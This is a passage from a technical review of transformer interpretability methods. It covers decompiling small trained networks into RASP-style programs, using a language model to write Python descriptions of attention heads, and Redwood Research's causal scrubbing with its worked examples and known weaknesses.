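After Zhang and colleagues hid the two most recent values of y from the network, it learned y(t) = −y(t−3) + x(t) + x(t−1), which follows from the first formula by using that formula to replace y(t−1). They present this as an advantage, since a scientist can steer the network towards a preferred form of the answer. It is a drawback for anyone who wants to know how ordinary transformers do these tasks, because the answer depends on the constraints.

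The method has been tried only at small scale. Most sequences had ten numbers, and the networks in the main experiments had one or two layers. Because a head fetches a single number, a computation that uses many positions may need more layers as the input grows. Larger networks also produced longer code. With four layers, the code for adding the last two numbers was 78 lines long, and much of it was redundant. Adding a penalty on the output weights reduced it to 22 lines.

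### Rewriting an ordinary transformer

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start from transformers with the standard GPT-2 design and ordinary training. Earlier attempts to recover RASP code used weights that a compiler had generated from a RASP program. The target language, D-RASP, differs from RASP mainly in how it handles attention. Its `select` gives each pair of positions a score instead of a one or a zero, and its `aggregate` applies softmax to the scores before averaging. A D-RASP program can therefore reproduce attention that is spread unevenly over several tokens.

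The method begins with an exact rewriting. The residual stream starts as the sum of a token vector and a position vector, and the program keeps these as separate variables, `token` and `pos`. An attention score multiplies the stream at one position by the stream at another, with a weight matrix W in between. As both streams are sums, the product expands:

```
(t + p) · W · (t′ + p′) = t·W·t′ + t·W·p′ + p·W·t′ + p·W·p′
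```

Each of the four terms becomes one `select` line. The head's output also splits into two new variables, one for the tokens it has gathered and one for the positions. Heads in the next layer can read these as well as the original two. Every variable stands for one path that information can take through the network, such as from the token through one head in layer 1 and another in layer 2. An MLP doesn't split this way because it isn't linear, so the exact program treats it as a single function of all the variables that reach it.

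Layer normalisation prevents this expansion. Before each block of attention heads and each MLP, the network subtracts the average of the stream's entries and divides the result by their spread. The spread depends on all the contributions at once, so they no longer separate into terms. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by a constant, which they find by training. If the network behaves practically the same afterwards, their theorem applies, and some D-RASP program computes the same function as the modified network. The program may differ from the original network, so the difference has to be measured.

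The exact program is also far too long to read. Consider a network with four heads per layer, and suppose that each MLP can be split into separate functions of one variable each, which Huang and colleagues attempt at a later stage. Each head adds its own version of every existing variable, which makes five times as many, and the MLP doubles that number. Each head also needs a `select` line for every pair of variables:

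| Layer | Variables before it | Pairs per head | Variables after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 400 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 4,000,000 | 20,000 |

Huang and colleagues trained a network of this size to find the most frequent letter in a string. Its full program has 16,201,616 lines, and 16 million of those are `select` lines in the last layer.

### Cutting the program down

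Nobody has to write those lines out. Huang and colleagues first remove whole connections between heads and MLPs, then single paths among the connections that remain, and only then single `select` terms. Every item has a gate. When the gate is closed, a constant takes the place of the information that would have passed through. Training adjusts the gates and the constants together so as to minimise

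```
difference between the original and pruned outputs + λ · number of items kept
```

A larger λ gives a shorter program and a worse match. Huang and colleagues try many values and keep the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%. Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program and the network give the same answer. If the answer has several tokens, all of them must agree.

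This kind of ablation changes the output less than substituting zeros or averages, because the constant is chosen to best preserve the output. This helps produce short programs, but it also means that a pruned program is partly the result of fitting, not just what remains of the original weights.

For the network that finds the most frequent letter, pruning left three lines. In a slightly simplified notation they are:

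```
a1         = aggregate(no selector, token)
logits     = project(a1, same letter)
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

With no selector, `aggregate` averages over all positions, so `a1` contains each letter's share of the string. The next line uses these shares as logits, so the program outputs the letter with the largest share. The full program for a one-layer network on the same task had 56 lines and reduced to the same three. The four-layer network's program uses only one head, in the first layer, so the answer depends very little on the other 15 heads.

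A short program can still contain large tables of numbers. In the copying task described below, the vocabulary has 154 tokens, so a `select` line that compares tokens has a table of 154 × 154 scores. Huang and colleagues try to replace each table with one from a small library of named patterns, which they call primitives. One of these is `k==q`, which has a high score wherever the two tokens are the same and zeros elsewhere. Others pick out the previous position or the marker at the start of the text. A second library contains simple functions to replace MLPs, including one that turns the largest entry of a vector into 1 and all others into 0.

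Sometimes no primitive fits. The program for sorting a list of distinct numbers begins with a `select` that favours numbers slightly larger than the current one, and then has this line:

```
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
```

Here the program keeps the MLP unchanged. Huang and colleagues inspected a dozen examples of its inputs and outputs and concluded that the MLP picks the largest entry, or outputs the end marker when no entry stands out. This interpretation is plausible, but the match accuracy doesn't test it, because the program runs the MLP itself rather than their description of it.

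### The copy program, line by line

One network learned to copy a list of numbers in which no number occurs twice. The input is a start marker, the list and a divider, after which the network has to repeat the list and finish with an end marker. The network has two layers with one head each. In simplified notation, the extracted program is:

```
1  s1 = select(query=pos, key=pos, key == query − 1)
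2  a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
3  s2 = select(query=token, key=a1, key == query;
               for markers: key == start)
4  a2 = aggregate(s2, token)
5  logits1 = project(a2, same token; nothing for markers)
6  logits2 = project(constant that favours the end marker)
7  prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

The query is the position that gathers information, and the key is a position it may gather from. For the list 1, 3, 4, 2, the variables take these values:

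| token | start | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | divider | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | start | start | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | divider | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **a2** | | | | | | 1 (and start) | 3 | 4 | 2 | divider |
| **output** | | | | | | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | end |

Line 1 selects the position just before the current one, and line 2 copies the token from there. `a1` then holds the previous token at every position except the start marker, which has nothing before it and can only attend to itself.

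Line 3 searches for a position whose previous token is the same as the current token. At the second 3, the program finds the 4 in the original list, because that 4 follows a 3. Line 4 copies the 4 into `a2`, and line 5 gives it a high logit. Since no number occurs twice in the list, there is never more than one match.

The markers need separate rules. At the divider, line 3 searches for positions whose previous token is the start marker. It finds the first number of the list, but also the start marker itself. Line 5 gives no logit to markers, so only the number receives one. At the end of the copy, the current token is 2, and the token that followed it earlier is the divider. Line 5 gives the divider no logit either, so all its logits are equal, and the constant in line 6 makes the program output the end marker.

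Lines 1 to 4 are the induction program, which uses two heads in sequence, as in the circuit Elhage and colleagues described. Zhou and colleagues had proposed this mechanism for copying on theoretical grounds. The pipeline recovered it from the weights of a trained network without anyone specifying it in advance, which is much better evidence that the network uses it.

### What a 90% match allows

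The 90% threshold is strict for long outputs, because a single wrong number in a copy of 100 numbers makes the whole string count as a mismatch. It is looser for tasks with one-bit answers, since random guessing would match half the time.

It also doesn't show which inputs make up the other 10%. Huang and colleagues measure the match mostly on inputs whose lengths are evenly distributed up to 150. A program would pass if it were wrong on every string longer than 135 and right on all the others, or if it always failed on some rare combination of tokens.

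The threshold is an especially weak test of whether a program predicts the network's mistakes. Suppose a network gives the right answer on 99% of inputs. A program that always gives the right answer then has a match accuracy of 99%, but predicts none of the network's errors.

The copy program may be a case of this. In its final form it copied 100% of test strings correctly and matched the network on 94%. If the program is always right, the network must be wrong on the other 6%. But in a separate test the network's error rate was below 1% at every length, which seems inconsistent with that figure.

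The threshold also doesn't apply to every published program, because it only decides whether pruning has succeeded. The later steps, which replace tables and MLPs with simpler ones, use looser limits, so the most readable version of a program is sometimes less accurate than the pruned one. For a program that takes three interleaved majority votes, the match fell from 92% after pruning to 80% in the final version. For one of the two counting programs, it fell from 94% to 86%.

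Finally, match accuracy compares only outputs, not the steps that produce them. The evidence that the program follows the network's steps comes from how it was made, by starting with an exact copy of the network and removing parts. This evidence is stronger than it would be for a program written from scratch, though the fitted constants and simplified tables weaken it. Huang and colleagues showed why the steps matter by extracting programs from the same network at two points in its training. The network's task was to copy strings in which numbers may repeat but no pair of neighbouring numbers appears twice. In the earlier program, one `select` matches the current number, another matches the number before it, and the position where both agree gets the highest total. In the later one, an MLP first combines three neighbouring numbers into a single variable, and one `select` compares these combinations.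 The network's accuracy was nearly the same at both points, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the mechanism kept changing after performance had levelled off.

### When extraction fails

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. A network length-generalises if it still does well on the longer inputs. Of eleven algorithmic tasks, eight had at least one such network, and the method extracted a program for all eight. It failed on the other three tasks, which were adding binary numbers, copying strings with many repetitions, and deciding whether the number of ones is even. Across all 31 networks and training checkpoints, the method extracted programs from the 13 with at least 90% accuracy on the longest inputs and from none of the other 18.

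The results were more mixed for formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. At each point in a string, the network had to predict all the symbols that could come next. Networks length-generalised on 14 of 17 languages, but the method found programs for only 9 of those 14 and for none of the other three.

One of the nine is the language of brackets nested at most four deep. Its program averages over all earlier tokens to get the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. An MLP then allows another opening bracket only if

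```
opening − closing < 4 · start
```

As in the counting program by Weiss and colleagues, the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share serves as the unit of measurement.

Some networks yield no program. Huang and colleagues suggest that networks which fail to generalise rely on more entangled mechanisms that don't resemble programs. There is some support for this in the pruning results. Most of the networks that failed the layer-normalisation step couldn't be pruned very far even with their original layer normalisation, so the constant doesn't fully explain the failures.

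Still, a failure shows only that this search found no short program of this form. Five networks generalised to longer strings, with 100% accuracy at every length, but yielded no program. Extraction failed on all five because they depended on real layer normalisation. One of them had learned brackets nested at most three deep. The method succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve, so a program for depth three probably exists too. A language that treats layer normalisation more flexibly, a larger library or a better search might find the missing programs.

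Whether a network counts as decompilable also depends on which inputs the program has to match it on. Six networks were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens and poor on the longest ones. When Huang and colleagues required a match only on the shorter inputs, three of the six became decompilable, while the match for the other three remained close to zero. The programs for the first three can't explain why those networks fail on long inputs, because the programs don't match the networks there.

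These networks are all small, and each was trained on a single task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied, but they consider it plausible that language models contain short sub-programs for particular tasks. Induction heads are their main reason for thinking so.

### Python for single attention heads

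Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, work with real language models of up to 3 billion parameters, but describe them one attention head at a time. They record a head's attention patterns on short, simple stories and give a summary of the strongest weights to another language model, usually Claude Sonnet 4. That model writes a Python function that predicts the attention pattern for a given sentence. It can revise the function once, after seeing where the predictions were best and worst. The functions may use standard language-processing software, for instance to find a verb's subject. Generating programs for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

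The score for a program is its overlap with the real pattern. With A for the head's attention from each token to each other token, and B for the program's prediction,

```
overlap = sum of min(A, B) / sum of max(A, B)
```

Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens as 0.8 and 0.2, and the program predicts 0.5 and 0.5. Taken token by token, the smaller values add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. Because the attention from each token sums to 1, an overlap of 70% means that the program places about 82% of the attention where the head does.

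The average overlap for the best available program was 79% in Llama-3B. It was 69% in GPT-2 small and 74% in TinyLlama according to the paper's main text, but 61% and 67% according to its appendix. The overlap was lower in BERT, where tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

A program can have a high overlap with an attention head and still miss the most important thing the head does. Many heads in language models send most of their attention to the first token, where it seems to have little effect. If a head did this for 19 tokens out of 20 and something useful for the twentieth, a program that always picks the first token would have an overlap of about 90% with it but miss the useful part. Hayes and colleagues note that many heads in Llama-3B attend mainly to the first token but occasionally do something else.

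They therefore added a causal test. While the model runs, they overwrite a head's attention pattern with the program's prediction and measure how much the model's performance drops. They call this an interchange intervention, although the replacement comes from a program rather than from the model's run on another input. They replace the heads with the highest overlap first. With 25% of heads replaced, average perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose by as little as 16%. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, replacing up to 30–40% of heads made no significant difference. However, each benchmark score is based on 200 questions, so a drop of a few percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

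How impressive this result is depends on how the model performs without the programs. When Hayes and colleagues gave heads a program of the wrong type, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads. This shows that a bad attention pattern does great damage, but it doesn't show that the model needs a good one. Deleting the same heads, by setting their contribution to zero, is a better test of that.

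Deleting heads often did about as little harm as replacing them with programs. In TinyLlama, the two had the same effect on perplexity until about a quarter of the heads were deleted or replaced. On the benchmarks, they were nearly indistinguishable up to about a third of the heads in TinyLlama and half in GPT-2. If a model does equally well without a head, its performance with a program in that head's place is no evidence that the program is right. Hayes and colleagues offer much the same explanation, that the heads programs fit best are largely ones the model can do without. The real evidence for the programs is that they did better than deletion on perplexity, at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B and at higher levels in TinyLlama.

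For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the program that fitted best was one that Claude had written for a different head. Choosing from the whole library raised the average overlap from 46% to 61% in GPT-2 and from 28% to 67% in TinyLlama. Hayes and colleagues conclude that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. This is probably true, since a program that picks the first token will fit any head that mostly does the same. But the results also mean that the programs written from a head's own data were often poor, and that the good fits came from trying hundreds of candidates. A program that fits many heads equally well also can't explain how those heads differ.

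These programs also describe a head only partially, even when they succeed in the replacement test. They take raw text as input, whereas the head works on vectors from earlier layers. If a function uses grammar software to find a verb's subject, and its prediction matches the head's attention, then the head's attention follows that grammatical relation, but the function doesn't explain how the network identifies the subject.

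The programs predict only where a head attends. What the head copies from there depends on a separate weight matrix, W_OV, which the replacement test leaves unchanged. The same Python function could therefore fit both a name mover head and a negative name mover head, although the two have opposite effects on the logit of the name they attend to.

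## Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a whole program description, including the meaning it gives to each part of the network. Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, introduced it in 2022 in *Causal Scrubbing*. At the time, most researchers chose experiments to suit each explanation, and a reader had to understand both the explanation and the network to judge the result. Chan and colleagues wanted a procedure that derives the experiment from the explanation.

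Every explanation implies that some differences between inputs don't matter at some point in the network. Causal scrubbing removes all of those differences at once and measures how much worse the network performs.

### The hypothesis and the two swaps

To run the test, a researcher has to write the explanation as a hypothesis with three parts:

- a model graph, which shows the network as a set of connected computations;
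- an interpretation graph, which is the program, with one node for each variable;
- a correspondence, which matches every node of the interpretation graph to a node of the model graph.

The researcher may redraw the network in any way that keeps its output the same on every input in the dataset. For example, they may split a head's output into two terms that sum to it. Any part of the network without a counterpart in the program counts as unimportant.

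This correspondence specifies which activation goes with which variable, but not what the activation should be when the variable is true or false. The test therefore checks only whether inputs that give a variable the same value are interchangeable at that point in the network.

Redwood Research explains the method with a small example. A network receives three numbers and predicts a label, True or False. Parts A, B and C each receive all three numbers, and part D combines their outputs. According to the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether at least one of them is. C and the third number don't matter. Here are the values of the three variables for five inputs, two of them from the original example:

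| Input | First above 3 (A) | Second above 3 (B) | At least one (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7 | yes | yes | yes |
| 8, 0, 4 | yes | no | yes |
| 9, 2, 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 1, 7, 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 2, 1, 9 | no | no | no |

The hypothesis permits two kinds of replacement. A same-value swap replaces a part's activation with the one it has on another input that gives its variable the same value. When the network runs on 5, 6, 7, A's activation can come from 8, 0, 4, because 5 and 8 are both above 3. B's activation can't, because 6 is above 3 and 0 isn't. D's activation can come from any of the first four inputs.

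In a free swap, something unimportant can take its value from any input. The activation of C may come from any of the five inputs, as may the second and third numbers that A receives and the first and third numbers that B receives.

### From the output back to the input

The algorithm makes as many swaps as it can in a single run. It starts at the output and works backwards, drawing a new input at each step. Suppose the reference input is 5, 6, 7, with the label True. One run might go like this:

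| Part | Input drawn | Reason | Numbers the part receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 8, 0, 4 | at least one number is above 3, as in 5, 6, 7 | none directly |
| A | 9, 2, 1 | the first number is above 3, as in 8, 0, 4 | 9, with 1 and 9 from the input 2, 1, 9 |
| B | 2, 1, 9 | the second number is not above 3, as in 8, 0, 4 | 1, with 8 and 4 from the input 8, 0, 4 |
| C | 1, 7, 3 | any input will do | 1, 7, 3 |

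A and B must agree with the input drawn for D, not with the reference input. D then combines a "yes" from A, a "no" from B and an irrelevant output from C. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still predict True, even though no part has received a number from the reference input.

Suppose A really checks whether the first number is above 6. When the reference is 8, 0, 4, the test sometimes gives A a 5. The network then predicts False while the label is still True, so the loss goes up.

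In pseudo-code, the algorithm is:

```
scrub(variable v, input x):
    if v is an input: return its value in x
    r = a random input
    for each part p that feeds the part matched to v:
        if p is matched to a variable w that feeds v:
            y = a random input on which w has the same value as on x
            value[p] = scrub(w, y)
        else:
            value[p] = activation of p on r
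    return the output of the part matched to v, given these values
```

All the unimportant parts that feed one node share the random input r. If each part had its own, the result would depend on whether the researcher represented a layer of eight attention heads as one node or as eight. The researcher can also sample a separate input for each part, but this tests a stricter hypothesis, because it assumes that the combination of those activations doesn't matter either.

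A researcher could make the swaps one at a time instead. Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of the method, defended the recursion, arguing that it gives a single number for the whole explanation. He saw no simpler way to get one. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, whereas the circuit score that Hanna and colleagues use does not intervene on connections inside the circuit. *Causal Abstraction* also classes the same-value swap as an interchange intervention in which both inputs give the variable the same value, so the output should stay the same.

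### Why resample

Earlier researchers often tested whether a part of a network was unimportant by replacing its activations with zero or an average. Chan and colleagues argue that this tests the wrong claim. Calling a part unimportant usually means that its activations carry no information the behaviour depends on, but later layers may still need those activations to have a normal size and spread. Resampling preserves both and removes only the connection with the current input.

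Suppose a network normally relies on parts 1 and 2, with part 3 as a backup that takes over when part 2 outputs zero. Setting part 2 to zero activates the backup, so performance hardly changes and part 2 looks unimportant. Resampling instead makes part 2 send information about the wrong input, so the backup stays inactive and performance falls. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they knocked out the name mover heads in GPT-2 small and other heads took over.

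Fixing a part of a network at its average can also shift the score by accident. Suppose a network that estimates house prices gives higher estimates when a certain part is at its average. Fixing the part there will improve the estimates for houses that the network undervalues and worsen them for the rest, whatever information the part carries.

### Results on a bracket checker

Chan and colleagues report results as loss recovered:

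```
loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss)
               / (shuffled loss − original loss)
```

The shuffled loss comes from scoring the network's predictions against the labels of other inputs. An explanation that preserves the original loss gets 100%, and one that does no better than shuffling gets 0%. The figure can be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't strictly a proportion.

Their first test case was a transformer with three layers of two heads each, which decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. It was right on 99.99% of random strings. The proposed program makes two checks:

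- the count check: the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing brackets;
- the depth check: reading from right to left, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones.

The string `())(()` passes the count check and fails the depth check.

Chan and colleagues made three claims about how the network runs this program. Claim 1 is that two heads pass the result of the count check to the output and a third head passes the result of the depth check. Claim 2 is that the two counting heads get their result from the position of the first bracket, where a first-layer head has stored the share of opening brackets. Claim 3 is that the third head receives a separate depth check from every position in the string.

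| Claims tested | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% |

The score falls as the explanation becomes more specific, because each extra claim permits more swaps. A run combines activations from four inputs under claim 1 and from up to 51 under all three claims. Of those 51, 42 go to the depth head, one for each position. One sign of imbalance is enough to make that head output "unbalanced". If 2% of swaps introduced a false sign of imbalance, a run with 40 swaps would contain at least one 55% of the time.

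The errors also add up. Claims 1 and 2 together give a loss of 0.53, claims 1 and 3 give 0.68, and all three give 1.22, about the sum of the first two losses. A lower score therefore doesn't make the detailed explanation worse than the general one, because both contain claim 1 and the detailed one has more places where it can be wrong.

The percentages make the explanations look better than they are, because the shuffled loss is a very weak baseline. The network is nearly always confident, so scoring it against shuffled labels gives a loss of 4.30. Since 26% of the strings in the dataset are balanced, a program that ignores the string and always gives a 26% probability of balance has a loss of 0.573. That is 87% loss recovered, compared with 72% for the full explanation.

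One of the researchers later acknowledged that the original report should have included this comparison. He still considered the explanation meaningful, because the scrubbed network stays confident and each of its mistakes therefore adds a lot to the loss. The accuracy figures partly support his view. The scrubbed network was right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", but this is still far below the original network's 99.99%.

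### Results on induction heads

The second test case was the induction program, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The Redwood team describes the experiments in a companion piece, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. The team used a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs, found two induction heads in its second layer, and measured the loss on texts that end in a token after which copying often helps.

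The scale here is different. The loss was 0.160 with the model intact and 0.213 when the two induction heads ran on an unrelated text. The team reported the percentage of this 0.053 gap that each hypothesis closed, so 0% means that the induction heads contribute nothing.

The hypotheses make separate claims about the query (what the current position looks for), the key (what each earlier position offers as a match) and the value (what the head copies). In the simple induction program, the query and the value depend only on the token at their own position. The key depends only on the previous token, which one head in the first layer supplies. The team tested these claims one at a time and then together, and added to the program wherever it fell short:

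| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple induction program | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average attention of all first-layer heads to the current and previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets the query and key use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Scrubs those heads again, but treats three of them as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
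| Adds special cases for some punctuation and articles | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The three-token version lets the heads match on more than one token. The name "Dursley" has three tokens, " D", "urs" and "ley". An earlier "urs" is a better match if it also follows a " D".

Three heads in the first layer mostly attend to earlier copies of the current token. Since a copy has the same token vector, the result is about the same as if they attended to the current token. The last two hypotheses account for this in the query. The version that scores 91% makes a weaker claim because it lets those heads and the previous-token head run normally. The team preferred the more specific version, which scores 86%.

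So the textbook program accounts for about a third of what these two heads contribute, even in a model of the size in which Elhage and colleagues first described it. The additions bring the figure close to 90%, but they make the program longer than three lines, and the result is not quite a program in the sense that the bracket checker is. In all but the last hypothesis, the team's interpretation graph was the model graph with some connections removed. It gave the remaining nodes no meaning, so every swap was a free swap. The last hypothesis adds one same-value swap. It classifies positions as typical or special, and for the key, the previous-token head's attention from a position may be swapped in only from a text where that position has the same type. The experiments show fairly well which routes carry the important information, but they show very little about what the heads do with it.

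### Vague claims and correlated features

A high score doesn't guarantee that a hypothesis is true. The easiest way to get one is to claim very little. For example, a hypothesis might say that the bracket network as a whole computes whether the string is balanced. This hypothesis has one variable, so it permits swaps only between strings with the same label, which leave the average loss unchanged. It therefore recovers 100% without explaining how the network computes the answer.

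The same thing can happen with a single step. Suppose a network receives two positive numbers, computes 1 divided by each, and checks whether the first result is smaller. A researcher might match this whole computation to one variable, "the first number is larger". The two descriptions agree on every input and permit the same swaps, and in a trial of 10,000 runs the scrubbed loss was zero. The hypothesis isn't false, but a reader may well think the network compares the numbers directly.

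An interpretation graph with a single node called "sorted list" can't distinguish quicksort from mergesort. Breaking the program into smaller steps solves this. A graph that includes quicksort's intermediate lists would fail on a network that runs mergesort, because it would permit activation swaps that change the mergesort result. More detail also lowers the score, so a percentage score means little unless the reader knows how detailed the hypothesis is.

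Causal scrubbing has more trouble with correlated features. Lee and colleagues imagine data in which "doctor" and "man" always occur together. Both features then permit the same swaps, so causal scrubbing can't show which one a part represents. A strong correlation is enough to hide most of the error. The Redwood team first described the count check without the condition that the string starts with an opening bracket. This incomplete version recovered 88%, and adding the condition raised the figure to 93%. The team couldn't have learned from the 88% that a condition was missing; they knew about it from earlier work on the network.

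The dataset also limits the test, because a same-value swap needs a second input with the same value. Redwood Research gives the example of a text in which a particular name occurs at three particular positions. The data probably contains no other such text, so the test can't check a claim about that pattern. Continuous variables raise a similar problem, because the algorithm requires exact matches and these are rare.

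### Errors that cancel out

Causal scrubbing passes some plainly false hypotheses. Tests on small hand-built computations with known steps showed that it can miss a mistake when the swaps help on some inputs and hurt on others.

In their simplest case, the task is to say whether exactly one of two bits is a 1 (the XOR function). The network doesn't solve it and just outputs the first bit. The hypothesis is that it outputs the second bit. The test therefore keeps the second bit and resamples the first, which makes the network's output random:

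| Input | Correct answer | Network's output | Original error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | | | **0.5** | **0.5** |

The average error doesn't change, which the researchers count as 100% recovered. The example is slightly unfair because the network performs at chance. Shuffled labels would also give an error of 0.5, so the formula for loss recovered would divide zero by zero.

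Their other case avoids this problem. The input is a list of numbers whose last entry is either 1 or −1, and the task is to add them up. The network computes the correct sum and then adds 2, so its error is always 2. According to the hypothesis, the last number doesn't matter. Resampling it leaves it unchanged half the time, and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time, a 1 becomes a −1, which cancels the extra 2 and makes the error 0. In the other quarter, a −1 becomes a 1, and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2. With random labels the error is 6, so the false hypothesis recovers exactly 100%.

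Checking the loss on each input separately exposes both mistakes. In the sum, scrubbing changes the average error from 2 to 1 for lists that end in 1, and from 2 to 3 for lists that end in −1. Redwood's team had begun to use this check, and the researchers recommend it too. The researchers also advise particular caution with networks that do badly at their task, since a swap has more room to reduce their loss.

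A more thorough remedy is to ignore the correct answers and compare the scrubbed network's outputs with the original ones. In the sum example, the two outputs differ by 2 half the time, so the hypothesis fails. Redwood's researchers objected that this would penalise explanations for leaving out harmless noise. Networks often represent several features in overlapping numbers, which causes small random errors in the output. Someone who wants to know why a network does well doesn't need to explain those errors, but a test that compares outputs would require it. In the extreme case, it would require an explanation of a network with random weights, which does nothing of interest.

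Critics replied that noise that is harmless on one dataset may do harm on another. For example, a leftover memorised rule might have no net effect on the loss in the test data but still ruin the network's performance on new data. Which side is right depends on what the explanation is for. Average loss is a suitable measure for explaining why a network performs well, but testing a program description that is supposed to predict the network's output, including its mistakes, requires comparing outputs.

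### When scrubbing improves the network

Swaps can also improve a network's performance, and this gain can hide a loss elsewhere. Redwood Research gives the example of the negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small, which lower the score of the correct name. If a hypothesis leaves these heads out, the test can scramble their output, which removes some of the harm they do on these prompts. The hypothesis then seems to explain more of the performance than it does, and the researcher may not notice that it also omits helpful parts of the network.

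Splitting up an error has a similar effect. When two parts of a network make the same random error, the errors add up in full, but if the test draws each part from a different input, the errors are independent and partly cancel. This seems to have happened with the bracket checker. One version of claim 3 recovered 77%, and the figure rose to 84% when the researchers made the claim more specific by drawing the components of the depth head's input from separate strings. They concluded that the rise was unjustified, because the more specific hypothesis also permits all the swaps that had produced the 77%.

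They also built a case in which a false hypothesis brings in information that the network doesn't have. In each round, the network can guess a bit that it can't compute or say "I don't know" for 0 points. In easy rounds, it gets 2 points for a right guess and loses 1 for a wrong one. In hard rounds, it gets 10 or loses 20. The best strategy is to guess in easy rounds, for an average of 0.5 points, and decline in hard ones. With equal numbers of both, the network averages 0.25 points per round.

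The false hypothesis is that the network gives the correct answer in hard rounds and its usual guess in easy ones. The test may then replace a hard round with any round that has the same answer predicted by the hypothesis. Half the time it picks another hard round, and the network answers "I don't know". The other half it picks an easy round in which the network's guess equals the correct answer to the hard one, and the network scores 10 points. Hard rounds now average 5 points. The average for easy rounds falls to 0.25, because the network now answers "I don't know" in half of them. The overall average is about 2.6, more than ten times the network's real average.

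### An adversary who picks the swaps

Chan and colleagues suspect that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation, so they propose a contest instead. A researcher puts forward a hypothesis, an adversary adds details to it, and the test permits only the swaps that both versions allow. If an added detail changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important.

In the guessing game, the adversary would add that the type of round matters. Hard rounds could then be swapped only with other hard rounds, and the average would drop from 2.6 to the true 0.25. An adversary could also have required the components of the depth head's input to come from the same string, which would have lowered the 84% back to 77%.

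This version does not catch the mistake in the sum. However the adversary groups the inputs, a swap from 1 to −1 remains as likely as a swap from −1 to 1, and the average error remains 2. The adversary can catch the mistake only by choosing individual swaps. Turning every −1 into 1 and leaving every 1 unchanged raises the average error to 3.

The worst permitted swap is a harsh standard, though, because a single strange input could lead us to reject an explanation that works nearly everywhere. It also gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is. For circuits, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) reports high percentiles of the difference between the circuit's and the model's outputs under resampling, as well as the maximum. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to look for harmful interventions without distorting the average. The evaluator draws suspicious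 interventions more often and gives each a smaller weight, so that one drawn five times as often as normal counts for a fifth as much. Asiaee also gives a simple bound by which about 18,400 runs are enough to estimate a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. By the same bound, the 2,000 runs behind each bracket result determine the accuracy to within about 0.03.

In the adversarial contest, the two sides may redraw the network in incompatible ways, and nobody yet knows how to combine their hypotheses when they do. The details an adversary adds might also make the final explanation too complicated for anyone to understand.

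### What the percentages mean

Some months after publication, Shlegeris wrote that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the results. If an explanation had recovered 95% of the loss, he would have been inclined to call it basically correct. When the percentage was lower, he couldn't tell whether the explanation was mostly right but missing a few minor factors, or too incomplete to be useful. He suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network, and using loss recovered only to guide the search for good explanations.

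His later review was more pessimistic. He still considered loss recovered by far the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation explains, but he now thought the method's main contribution was its negative results. Induction heads had turned out to be less simple than many researchers claimed, and the results for indirect object identification were mediocre. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, or was likely to. The results were part of why Redwood gave up interpretability research a few months later, and he was glad it did.

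Another researcher replied that the method had worked reasonably well on toy models. He had written his own version to check published explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic (addition that wraps round, as on a clock), and the explanations held up quite well. Two others had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. These results show that explanations with real content can pass the test, but they don't contradict Shlegeris, whose claim was about larger models.

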